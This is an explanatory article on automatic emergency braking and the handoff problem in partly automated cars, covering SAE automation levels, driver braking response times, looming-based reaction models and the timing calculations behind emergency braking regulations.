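# Automatic emergency braking and the handoff problem in partly automated cars

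## What these systems do and what they leave to the driver

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes without the driver's input. Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed continuously, while the driver supervises at all times. Many new cars have both, so the driver's role changes from driving with emergency braking as a backup to supervising the car when partial automation is on.

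Suppose a driver going 50 km/h through a town looks down at a bag on the passenger seat while a delivery van is stopped ahead. A red symbol lights up, a fast beeping starts, and the car brakes hard and stops short of the van before the driver has moved. The federal rule for new American cars, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), includes a similar test. A car approaches a stationary vehicle at 10 to 80 km/h. The test driver lifts off the accelerator after the warning but does not brake, and the car must stop without touching the other vehicle. The rule applies to most new cars from September 2029.

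A driver whose car is steering itself and holding its speed on a motorway may have had nothing to do for twenty minutes when the same van appears, broken down in the lane ahead. If the car's sensors do not detect the van, the car gives no warning, and the driver has to see the van, realise that the car is not slowing, and brake. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in October 2025 on an expressway in Jiangxi Province. A Changan Qiyuan A07 in assisted mode did not detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane, and the collision killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators named the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system as the primary causes.

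The driver can be blamed for something the car failed to detect because of how engineers and regulators have divided the work between car and driver.

### The individual systems

These systems are separate products, and their names are easy to mix up. Forward collision warning uses a sound and light to warn the driver of an imminent collision ahead, but leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes, and some versions respond to pedestrians or to cross traffic at junctions as well.

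Adaptive cruise control also uses the brakes. It holds a set speed and slows to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead, and some versions can follow a queue to a standstill and set off again. A car may run adaptive cruise control and emergency braking at once, with the second ready to brake in an emergency.

Steering assistance also comes in two forms. Lane keeping briefly corrects the steering when the car nears or crosses a lane marking. Lane centring steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of the lane. If the driver lets go of the wheel with only lane keeping switched on, the car will drift until it reaches a line.

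Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, calls this combination "active driving assistance" in *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024). Only some versions require the driver's hands on the wheel. The industry calls the more capable versions "Level 2+", which is not an official level. In China, the most capable class is navigation-assisted driving, in which the car follows a planned route and makes its own lane changes and turns while the driver supervises.

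### Who steers, who watches, who steps in

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the official levels of driving automation, which run from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts systems mainly by how they divide three jobs between the human and the machine: steering and controlling the speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, and acting as the fallback. The fallback takes over the driving, or brings the car to a safe stop, when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

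| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Ordinary driving, with or without emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control or lane centring |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control and lane centring together |
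| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, when asked | Driving in motorway traffic jams |

At Levels 4 and 5 the system is its own fallback and needs nobody in the driver's seat.

The driver does less physical work at Level 2 than at Level 1 but remains fully responsible. In its one-page chart of the levels, SAE (2022) tells people using Level 2 features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals" and they are not steering. Only at Level 3 does the car take over watching the road. The person may then look away, but must resume driving after a takeover request, the car's signal to do so.

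The amount of notice the driver gets changes at the same point. SAE issued the classification jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, and iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* gives examples of failures. When a camera fails in a Level 1 steering system, the feature displays a message and disengages at the same moment, so the driver has to steer immediately. When a radar fails in a Level 3 system, the car issues a request for the driver to take over and continues driving at a lower speed for several seconds.

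The standard's definition of a "system failure" excludes momentary lapses by Level 1 and Level 2 features caused by inherent design limits. A partly automated car that overlooks a stationary vehicle, such as the broken-down van, may therefore be working as its makers specified, in which case it has no fault to report and shows no message. Part of the driver's job is to notice the lapse.

These levels describe who is supposed to do what, not how capable the car is. SAE is explicit that a "role" is the one the design assigns, regardless of what people actually do, so a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. Similarly, a car that can cross a whole city without help remains at Level 2 as long as its maker requires someone to supervise. The level depends on which feature is on at the time, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip,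 and its driver has to keep track of which one applies.

### The system as backup, or the driver as backup

Strictly speaking, emergency braking does not belong on SAE's scale of driving automation levels. SAE defines driving automation as performing some or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Emergency braking and lane keeping act only momentarily during a hazard, and such an intervention, in SAE's words, "does not change or eliminate the role of the driver". Charts and tables that include these systems put them at Level 0. *Safety Impacts of Active Safety and Driving Automation Features* (2025), a later SAE report, also separates features that act intermittently to avoid crashes from features that take over some or all of the driving.

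An emergency system backs up the driver, while partial automation relies on the driver to step in when the system falls short. Most of the difficulty with partly automated cars follows from this difference.

It matters whether the driver or the system is the backup, because a person may miss more when supervising than when driving. Suppose, for illustration, that a person who is driving overlooks one stopped vehicle in a thousand, an automatic system overlooks one in ten, and their lapses are independent. With emergency braking as the backup, both miss the same vehicle once in ten thousand times. If the driver supervises the system instead, that rate stays the same only if the driver remains as attentive, which may not be true after an hour of watching the car drive itself. If supervising makes the driver ten times as likely to miss a stopped vehicle, a crash also becomes ten times as likely,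 even though the system is unchanged.

A machine backing up a driver checks the road ahead many times a second and can start braking within a fraction of a second. A person backing up a machine has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing needs doing, and then responds much more slowly. The person's cue is also harder to read, because instead of reacting to a van ahead, they have to notice that the car hasn't reacted to it. That requires some idea of what the car would normally have done by now. Researchers who study pilots and drivers call the result of getting this wrong an automation surprise.

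If automatic emergency braking misses a hazard, the driver is in roughly the same position as someone without the system, already in control of the car and perhaps already braking. Under partial automation, the car does not slow for a missed hazard until the driver brakes.

In practice the two arrangements overlap. SAE notes that cars at any level of automation may also have crash-avoidance features, so a typical Level 2 car has a system that drives, a driver who backs it up, and an emergency system that backs up the driver. The emergency system is worth having, but it probably adds less protection than it seems to. SAE also notes that driving automation may share hardware and software with other parts of the car. If emergency braking depends on the same radar or camera as the cruise control, both may fail to detect the same vehicle, so their failures can't be assumed to be independent.

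Legal responsibility broadly follows the same division. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the driver remains liable at Level 2 and the manufacturer is at Level 3 and above. This has shaped which systems carmakers are willing to sell.

### From antilock brakes to supervised city driving

The earliest electronic aids measured only the car itself. Antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, went into series production in 1978. Mercedes-Benz's *40 years of assistance systems* quotes Frank-Werner Mohn, once responsible for driver assistance at the company, as saying what was new was that a driver could brake fully and still steer around the obstacle. Electronic stability control followed in 1995. It used a gyroscope to sense the car's rotation and helped keep it on the path the driver was steering. *Three Decades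 of Driver Assistance Systems* (Bengler, Dietmayer and colleagues, 2014) cites studies that ranked such controls second only to the seatbelt in protecting the people inside. Stability control also let later engineers control the brakes by computer. Bosch, which makes these parts, uses the same hardware to build up brake pressure when a driver does not react to a collision warning.

The next systems used sensors that monitor the car's surroundings. Bengler and colleagues date adaptive cruise control to 1999, when it worked only above 30 km/h, but caution that any such date depends on what one counts as the first system. Its radar was soon also used for emergency braking. In May 2003 Honda (2003) announced what it called the world's first collision mitigation brake system, for the Inspire saloon. A radar with a range of about 100 metres tracked the vehicle ahead. If the gap became too short,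 an alarm sounded and the word "BRAKE" appeared on the instrument panel. If the gap kept shrinking, the car braked lightly and tugged the seatbelt two or three times. The system braked hard only once it had calculated that a crash was unavoidable, to reduce the speed of impact, so the driver was still responsible for preventing the crash.

Around 2010, Volvo and Ford began selling low-speed systems that used cheap short-range laser sensors and could prevent minor collisions in town. A few years later, the first traffic-jam assistants combined steering with speed control on congested motorways and allowed hands-off driving at up to 30 km/h. The emergency and convenience systems developed in parallel and shared some components.

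These systems have spread at different rates. In 2016 carmakers agreed with the US regulator and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to fit emergency braking voluntarily, and PARTS credits that agreement with much of the rise in its figures. The figures cover nine manufacturers with about 80% of the American market, but not Tesla, and the data for the 2023 model year stop at the end of July.

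| Share of new US cars with the system | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | 12.8% | 57.8% | 94.0% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 4.0% | 56.3% | 94.0% |
| Lane keeping | 1.4% | 49.6% | 86.3% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4.7% | 46.4% | 68.2% |
| Lane centring | 0.8% | 18.1% | 53.9% |
| Partial automation | 0% | 4.9% | 33.8% |

These figures count installed systems, whether or not drivers use them. That matters little for emergency braking, which works in the background, but a good deal for partial automation, which the driver has to switch on.

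China has gone further with partial automation. *Over 20,000 test licenses for intelligent connected vehicles issued in China* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites ministry figures for this year showing Level 2 systems in 70.5% of passenger cars and navigation-assisted driving in 34.2%. Prices have fallen quickly. *Shift in intelligent EVs enthuses consumers* (People's Daily Online) reports that Huawei plans to bring supervised city driving in 2026 to cars costing around 150,000 yuan ($21,500). Such features had mostly been limited to models above 300,000 yuan. A mandatory Chinese safety standard for single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted Level 2 systems takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (Global Times, 2026).

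The German carmakers that pioneered Level 3, which lets the driver stop watching the road, are pulling back from it. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its eyes-off system from the 7 Series this year and that Mercedes-Benz is likely to do the same with the S-Class. The systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. China has allowed a first batch of Level 3 cars onto designated roads, but for now the industry is mostly working on more capable cars that a human still has to supervise.

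The cars on the road change much more slowly than new models do, and the average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2023) estimates that only 23% of registered American vehicles had automatic emergency braking in 2022. A more recent forecast by the institute, cited by the National Safety Council, is that 55% will have it in 2029, and 24% will have both adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

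## How long a driver takes to brake

Most measured response times for drivers fall between about 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, according to the National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for American traffic engineers. At 80 km/h, a car travels 11 m in 0.5 seconds and 56 m in 2.5 seconds. Drivers differ, but much of the range in response times comes from the situations they face.

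### From seeing to slowing

The handbook divides a driver's reaction into detection, identification, decision and response. For example, a driver approaching a broken-down van notices a shape in the lane, recognises it as a stationary vehicle, chooses to brake rather than steer, and moves a foot from the accelerator to the brake. Visual Expert, Marc Green's website on human perception and accidents, also counts the time the brakes take to engage after the driver presses the pedal.

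Drivers take longer still to reach full braking. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, analysed recordings of real emergencies and found that deceleration typically rose at a roughly constant rate before levelling off, and rose faster when the collision was closer. Some drivers pressed the pedal in steps.

Some researchers measure the time until the driver's foot reaches the pedal and others until the car begins to slow, so a difference of a tenth of a second or two between studies may come only from how the time was measured. Takeover time is a separate measure that starts at a takeover request.

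### What experiments have measured

Drivers respond fastest when they know what is coming. *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (Coley, Wesley and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment, published by Johansson and Rumar in 1971, in which drivers knew they had to brake at the sound of a klaxon but did not know when it would sound. Corada gives the motorists' mean response time as 0.66 seconds.

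Other researchers timed drivers who did not know they were being watched. The Transportation Research Board (TRB), an American research body, lists three such studies from the 1980s, with between 579 and 1,644 drivers each. Drivers took an average of 1.2 to 1.3 seconds to brake after an unexpected signal, but one in twenty took about 2.4 seconds or longer.

In a 1993 study, *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, Lerner had people aged from 20 to over 70 drive their own cars on real roads. Once they were at ease, a large barrel rolled out in front of them. They took an average of 1.5 seconds to brake.

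Coley and colleagues, at the British transport laboratory TRL, combined results from several driving-simulator trials. The hazards were pedestrians and cars emerging into the driver's path, a vehicle braking ahead, a collapsing motorway gantry, and a stationary vehicle some way down the road.

| Event | Setting | Mean time to brake | 85% of drivers had braked by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaxon, with instructions to brake | Road | 0.66 s | – | Corada |
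| Pedestrian or car emerges into path | Simulator | 0.85 s | 1.02 s | Coley and colleagues |
| Unexpected signal | Road, drivers unaware | 1.21–1.30 s | 1.78–1.90 s | TRB |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | Simulator | 1.30 s | 2.01 s | Coley and colleagues |
| Barrel rolls out | Road | 1.5 s | 1.9 s | Coley and colleagues, on Lerner |
| Gantry collapses | Simulator | 1.53 s | 1.84 s | Coley and colleagues |
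| Stationary vehicle ahead | Simulator | 3.52 s | 4.79 s | Coley and colleagues |

Some of the variation in measured response times comes from when the timing starts. In a much-cited test-track study by Olson and Sivak, 49 younger drivers took an average of 1.10 seconds to respond to an unexpected object, and 15 older drivers took 1.06. Visual Expert points out that the drivers later returned to the scene and showed the experimenters where they had first seen the object. The averages therefore leave out any time when the object was visible but the driver had not noticed it.

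Road designers can handle this uncertainty by choosing a response time long enough for nearly all drivers. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports four coordinated braking studies in which 95% of drivers responded to an unexpected object within 2.0 seconds, and American highway guidance allows 2.5 seconds.

Green's 2000 literature review tied response times to how far the driver expects the event. As Markkula and colleagues summarise it, a driver takes 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to respond to a fully anticipated event, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected one such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise such as something suddenly entering the road. Heikki Summala objected that drivers can respond to a highly unexpected event within a second if it is urgent enough. The TRL results fit his objection. Drivers braked soonest, at 0.85 seconds,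 for pedestrians and cars that came out in front of them, compared with Green's 1.5 seconds for such events. They were slowest for the stationary vehicle, probably because it was too far away to look like a hazard when it first came into view.

### The growing image

As a car closes on an obstacle, the obstacle's image on the driver's retina grows, an effect researchers call looming. The angle that a vehicle fills, θ, is roughly its width divided by its distance, in radians. A stationary car 1.8 m wide fills about half a degree at 200 m. If the driver is approaching it at 80 km/h, its image grows by an eighth over the next second. At 50 m, it grows by four fifths in a second. The stationary car therefore seems to stay almost the same size for a long time and then grow very quickly.

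Inverse tau is the angle's rate of growth divided by the angle itself. It is approximately one divided by the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. An inverse tau of 0.2 per second means a collision in about five seconds. The driver doesn't need to know the distance or the speed, because the angle and its rate of growth are both visible in the image.

Markkula and colleagues tested whether looming explains when people brake. They started with 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a car, truck or bus closed in on the vehicle ahead, most of them from an American project that put cameras and sensors in the vehicles of more than 3,000 volunteers. Video reviewers marked where each driver was looking and how wide the vehicle ahead appeared from moment to moment.

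The usable events split sharply at an inverse tau of about 0.2. In 142 of them, the driver looked back at the road after looming had already passed that level. All but one of these drivers began braking within a second, and their average of 0.42 seconds was faster than that of the drivers who were waiting for a klaxon. Markkula and colleagues suggest that some drivers sensed the looming in their peripheral vision and started moving a foot before their eyes were back on the road.

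In another 122 events the driver was watching as the threat developed. Two thirds of these drivers braked within a second after looming reached 0.2, while 16% braked earlier and 18% later. Some of the latest responses came when the vehicle ahead had given a misleading cue, for example by signalling to leave the motorway and then stopping in the lane.

Brake lights explained little about when drivers braked. They had been on throughout in 59% of the events and off throughout in 7%. When they came on while the driver was looking, the driver braked over a second later in more than half of cases, and sometimes five or six seconds later. Similarly, in an older roadside method that Coley and colleagues describe, researchers pulled in ahead of a member of the public and turned on their brake lights without slowing down. They found that drivers did not need to respond quickly, because the gap was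 not closing.

These recordings leave out drivers who avoided a near-crash by braking early and gently. Markkula and colleagues accept that this could explain why few responses came below the 0.2 level, but argue that it can't explain why so many came just above it. Their timing pattern also accounted for 73% of the variation in average response time across four simulator studies, which did not select drivers in this way. The 0.42-second figure applies only to drivers who looked up in time, because the analysis excluded 11 who were still looking away at the moment of the crash or closest approach.

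### Accumulating evidence

A fixed looming threshold describes the average driver fairly well but does not explain why people facing the same threat brake at such different moments. Markkula and colleagues favour an account from laboratory psychology, in which evidence for an action builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a level that triggers the action. Weak looming from a distant car adds evidence slowly, which leaves time for noise to make one driver reach that level seconds before another, whereas strong looming adds it so fast that everyone brakes almost at once. A junction ahead or a set of brake lights also adds evidence for braking, and a turn signal on the vehicle in front subtracts it.

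But drivers often close on a vehicle deliberately, and then the looming doesn't alarm them. Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2018), in *Great expectations*, explain this with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain continually predicts what its senses will report and acts on the errors. Someone following a car on an otherwise empty motorway predicts no looming. If the car ahead slows, its image grows, and the driver can resolve the mismatch by accepting that the gap is closing or by braking to restore the view they predicted. A driver approaching a red light already expects the car in front to slow, so there is little error to act on. By the same reasoning, a driver whose car has slowed for every vehicle during an hour of automated driving will expect it to slow for the next one.

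This changes where the clock should start. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, start it at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver had reason to expect. Engström's team at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, wanted a human benchmark for its own cars. Brake lights on an open motorway count as surprising, and brake lights in front of a visible queue do not. They then measured the "ramp-up time", from that first surprise until the image of the vehicle ahead was growing at 0.05 radians per second (about three degrees), by which point the closing gap should be plain. In 36 crashes and near-crashes with alert drivers whose eyes were on the road, the best-fitting line was

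response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

If the evidence arrives all at once, the driver responds in 0.63 seconds, and each second the evidence takes to build up adds about half a second. The correlation was moderate, at 0.55, so individual drivers still varied a good deal. The team also applied the line to four simulator studies that were not used to fit it, in all of which the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly.

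| Time gap when the vehicle ahead braked | How hard it braked | Drivers | Observed mean response | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0.60 g | 10 | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.35 g | 48 | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.51 g | 20 | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 2.5 s | 0.55 g | 8 | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

A constant 1.25 seconds would be close to the average in the first study but off by nearly two seconds in the last. The line is much closer to the averages, but there are only four of them to test it against, and its estimates are well below the slowest responses.

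The method depends on people judging from video what a driver expected. Engström's team also sketched a version that computes surprise from a machine-learned forecast of what other vehicles will do. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance is about ten times as surprising as one with an even chance. Evidence A then builds up according to

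dA/dt = k·s(t) + λ·A(t) + noise,

where s is the surprise at each moment, k sets how strongly it counts, and λ lets old evidence leak away. The driver acts when A reaches a threshold. A low threshold gives quick responses and more false alarms.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a simulated driver that also chooses what to do. In one run, it was following a car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds when that car braked hard. The simulated driver took 1.4 seconds to respond, with 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to abandon its plan, and 0.2 to move its foot.

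They also compared the simulated driver with people in a simulator who met an oncoming car drifting into their lane. The people typically took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from the start of the drift to brake or steer. When the car headed straight at them, most crashed, and so did the simulated driver in 82% of runs. The other car's path was hard for both to predict. The simulated driver was also programmed to predict that the car would return to its own lane, which delayed the simulated driver's evasive maneuver.

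*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to traffic. In several comparisons these models did better than fixed delays or simple thresholds, but they did not always do better than other kinds of model. In one braking study, a statistical regression fitted the data better. An early looming model matched drivers behind slowing vehicles but braked too early behind stationary ones. Most of the publications included no test on new data, and 23 of the 28 share an author with the review. The evidence that response time depends on the situation is stronger than the evidence for any particular mechanism.

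### Fifty metres from a stopped car

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), 50 m from a stopped vehicle, on a dry road where it can brake at 9 m/s². Braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 27.4 m. That leaves 22.6 m, which the car covers in just over a second.

| Response time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 7 m | Stops with 16 m to spare |
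| 1.0 s | 22 m | Stops with less than half a metre to spare |
| 1.25 s | 28 m | Hits at 35 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 33 m | Hits at 50 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 44 m | Hits at 71 km/h |

An automatic system that responds in 0.3 seconds stops the car comfortably, while a driver who takes 1.5 seconds has a serious crash. A driver who brakes half a second later than one who just stops in time hits the vehicle at 50 km/h, because a car loses most of its speed in the last few metres of braking.

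The table assumes full braking from the first instant. If deceleration takes half a second to build up, the system's margin shrinks to about 10 m and the 1.5-second driver hits the vehicle at about 62 km/h. The table also assumes that the system recognises the vehicle at 50 m and brakes immediately, but an emergency system may be designed to wait until little time is left to brake or steer.

Timing both reactions from 50 m is the bigger simplification. A driver who looks up at that point sees strong looming and, reacting in the 0.42-second average from the recorded emergencies and braking equally hard, would stop with 13 m to spare. It is unclear from the looming research when a driver who has been watching all along would react. Inverse tau reaches 0.2 when the stopped vehicle is 111 m away, leaving plenty of room to stop. Markkula and colleagues found that a growth rate of 0.02 radians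 per second marked much the same dividing line in their recordings, but at this closing speed a vehicle 1.8 m wide does not reach that rate until it is 45 m away.

An attentive driver may not have to wait for looming. Hazard lights, people standing on the verge or cars swerving out of the lane can alert the driver to the vehicle earlier, and an emergency system that tracks only the obstacle ahead may use none of these cues. Waymo (June 2026) described a reference model of a competent driver, built on the same surprise-based approach, that can anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict. Anticipation can make a large difference. A driver who grows suspicious a little over 100 m away and slows gently to 60 km/h by 50 m away can still take 1.5 seconds to brake hard and stop with almost 10 m to spare.

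## How emergency systems detect a danger and act

Many times a second, an emergency-braking system detects objects ahead, predicts whether the car will hit one, calculates how much time is left before impact, and then warns the driver, brakes or does nothing. The hardest part is deciding when to brake. Above roughly 55 km/h, the car has to start braking while the driver could still steer around the obstacle, or it won't stop in time.

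### From sensor readings to objects

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h towards a stopped van. Most emergency systems scan the road with radar, a camera or both. The radar sends out radio waves and uses the echo's delay to measure the distance to the van and the shift in its frequency to measure the closing speed. Radar shows shapes only coarsely, so a camera is better for recognising the van and working out which lane it is in, but the software has to estimate the distance from the camera's image.

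The software then combines the readings, a step engineers call fusion. If the radar picks up something 100 m ahead and the camera image shows a vehicle in the same direction, the software treats them as one object with a position, a speed and a width. It matches that object to each new set of readings to build a list of tracked objects.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup emergency braking system for an experimental automated car. The system can brake if the main one misses something, and it uses a laser scanner instead of radar and a camera. A single scan gives an object's position, but estimating its speed takes several, so the software applies two separate tests. It can brake for an object that already blocks the path close ahead, even if the object's speed is unknown. Once the speed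 is known, it can also brake for an object that will still be in the way when the car arrives. Unless the object is very close, the evidence has to persist over consecutive scans, so that one noisy reading does not stop the car.

Waiting for two more readings to confirm a detection takes 0.1 seconds if the sensor delivers 20 a second, and a car at 80 km/h travels 2.2 m in that time. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites estimates by Hamberg, Hendriks and Bijlsma that an automatic system takes about 0.17 seconds to sense that it needs to brake, with a detection error of about 0.05 seconds.

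The software must also predict its own car's path. On a straight road the path is a strip as wide as the car, but on a tight bend the corners of the body sweep out a wider area. Pan and colleagues simulated cars turning towards a stationary obstacle at the outer edge of that area, and compared three ways of drawing it. A simple strip often missed the obstacle, and a parallelogram detected it too late for the car to stop. Only an outline calculated from the movement of the car's four corners detected the obstacle every time and prevented every collision. If the software draws the area too wide, however, kerbs and parked cars appear to be in the way.

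### Measuring the threat

Time to collision, d/v, gives a first measure of the danger, where d is the gap to the object and v is the closing speed. A second measure uses the same two numbers:

required deceleration = v² / (2d)

The required deceleration is the constant rate of braking that would just prevent contact. It rises slowly at first as the car approaches the van, then steeply. The last column compares it with full braking at 9 m/s².

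| Distance to the van | Time to collision | Required deceleration | Share of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4.5 s | 2.5 m/s² | 27% |
| 50 m | 2.3 s | 4.9 m/s² | 55% |
| 35 m | 1.6 s | 7.1 m/s² | 78% |
| 27.4 m | 1.2 s | 9.0 m/s² | 100% |

Simple systems brake when the time to collision falls below a fixed threshold, usually 2 seconds according to *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021). A single threshold does not suit all speeds. With 1.5 seconds left, a car closing at 30 km/h needs to brake at only 2.8 m/s², which is ordinary braking, but a car closing at 120 km/h would need 11.1 m/s², which is more than its tyres can deliver. Some designs also raise the threshold as the road gets more slippery. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², a car closing at 80 km/h must start braking 2.2 seconds before the predicted collision, compared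 with 1.2 seconds on a dry road.

Both formulas also assume that the closing speed is constant, which is wrong when the car ahead is braking. If two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 20 m apart, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. After the front car brakes at 6 m/s² for one second, the gap is 17 m and the simple formula gives 2.8 seconds. If the front car keeps braking, the actual time to impact is 1.6 seconds. Better systems therefore include acceleration in the prediction.

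### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Dividing the braking distance, v²/(2a), by the speed turns it into a time before impact, where a is the deceleration. Brakes do not reach full force at once, so the formula adds the time effectively lost while they build up:

last moment to brake = v / (2a) + build-up time

Steering works differently. The car has to move sideways by a distance w before it reaches the obstacle. With a constant sideways acceleration a_y, it moves ½·a_y·t² in a time t, which gives:

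last moment to steer = √(2w / a_y)

A car needs 0.85 seconds to move 1.8 m sideways with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², whether it is travelling at 50 km/h or 120 km/h. The time before impact at which it must start braking to avoid a collision grows in proportion to its speed, and with a deceleration of 9 m/s² it passes 0.85 seconds at 55 km/h.

| Speed | Last moment to steer | Last moment to brake, full force at once | With 0.25 s for build-up |
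|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.85 s | 0.46 s | 0.71 s |
| 55 km/h | 0.85 s | 0.85 s | 1.10 s |
| 80 km/h | 0.85 s | 1.23 s | 1.48 s |
| 100 km/h | 0.85 s | 1.54 s | 1.79 s |
| 120 km/h | 0.85 s | 1.85 s | 2.10 s |

Steering also takes a moment to build up, so a fair comparison would add something to the second column too. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues simulated a compact car making a full lane change, with limits on how far and how fast the steering wheel could turn. At 60 km/h, the car could avoid a stationary car by steering until 1.01 seconds before impact and by braking until 1.09 seconds before. If the stationary car blocked only half of the moving car's width, steering could start later than braking from 50 km/h upward. At low speeds, braking could still avoid the crash after it was too late to steer.

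An emergency braking system cannot reliably determine what the driver intends and usually has incomplete information about the scene, according to Seiniger (2021) in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, a presentation from Germany's federal road research institute. A driver closing quickly on a lorry, for example, may be about to change lanes and overtake it. Braking by mistake could endanger other traffic. Seiniger concludes that intervention is safe once the driver can no longer steer clear, about 1 second before impact for cars and 2 seconds for lorries, and that regulations can require braking only within that time.

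Waiting that long means accepting some collisions. A car that starts braking 0.85 seconds before impact, and takes a quarter of a second to build up braking force, hits a stationary vehicle at 24 km/h from an initial speed of 50 km/h, at 30 km/h from 55, and at 36 km/h from 60. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which many countries outside the United States apply to cars and vans, originally allowed an unladen car to hit a stationary one at 25, 30 and 35 km/h from those speeds. This close match suggests that the regulation's limits reflect both how long a system should leave the driver free to steer and how hard cars can brake. With the same delay, a car travelling at 80 km/h hits at 57 km/h, but braking still removes about half of its kinetic energy.

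The American standard requires a car to avoid contact from up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. By the figures in the table, it has to start braking about 0.6 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer. Designers can lower the risk of interfering with a driver who could still steer away by having the system check whether an escape is available. Pan and colleagues describe methods that calculate which combinations of steering, braking and accelerating would still avoid a crash, and brake when none is left. If a lorry occupies the next lane, it may already be too late to steer away, and the system can brake earlier if it has detected the lorry.

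### Warning, braking and release

The UN regulation requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking if the system can foresee a collision with a car that early, and an immediate warning if it cannot. A warning of 0.8 seconds is often too short for the driver to act, since a driver who takes 1.25 or 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise will feel the car braking before reaching the pedal. Some systems warn earlier. In Seiniger's example for a passenger car, the warning comes 3.8 seconds before impact and the braking starts 2.2 seconds before, which gives the driver 1.6 seconds to respond before the car brakes.

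Many designs brake gently before they brake hard. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) describes four simulated algorithms for protecting cyclists and pedestrians. All four first braked at 4 m/s² when the time to collision was between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds, and braked at 9 m/s² in an emergency. They differed in what triggered emergency braking. One relied on time to collision alone. Another also waited until the car could no longer swerve clear, and a third waited until neither the car nor the cyclist could. Each added condition avoids some unnecessary braking but may delay braking that is needed.

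Gentle braking does little harm if the system is mistaken and helps a good deal if the danger is real. If the car approaching the van at 80 km/h brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second from 40 m away and then brakes fully, it stops about 3 m short. If it instead waits that half second before braking fully, it hits the van at about 31 km/h. The *UN R152* (2026) entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a proposal to allow stronger braking for short periods while the warning is still active.

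The brakes also add a delay. Esquer and colleagues used an average for compact cars of 0.065 seconds between pressing the pedal and the first slowing, after which deceleration rises by 25 m/s² every second. In *Research on Longitudinal Active Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Emergency Braking Pedestrian System*, a simulated car's deceleration lagged up to 0.286 seconds behind what the system commanded.

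These figures give an approximate timetable for an emergency stop from 80 km/h on a dry road.

| Stage | Typical time | Distance covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing the need to brake | 0.17 s | 4 m | Hamberg, Hendriks and Bijlsma |
| Warning before emergency braking | 0.8 s or more | 18 m or more | UN regulation |
| Brake command to first slowing | 0.07 s | 1 m | Esquer and colleagues |
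| Build-up to 9 m/s² | 0.36 s | 8 m | Calculated from Esquer and colleagues |
| Full braking to a stop | 2.3 s | 24 m | Calculated |

The system may release the brakes before the car comes to a standstill. The UN regulation allows this once the danger has passed, such as when the van pulls away or the driver steers clear of it.

### Pedestrians, darkness and crossing traffic

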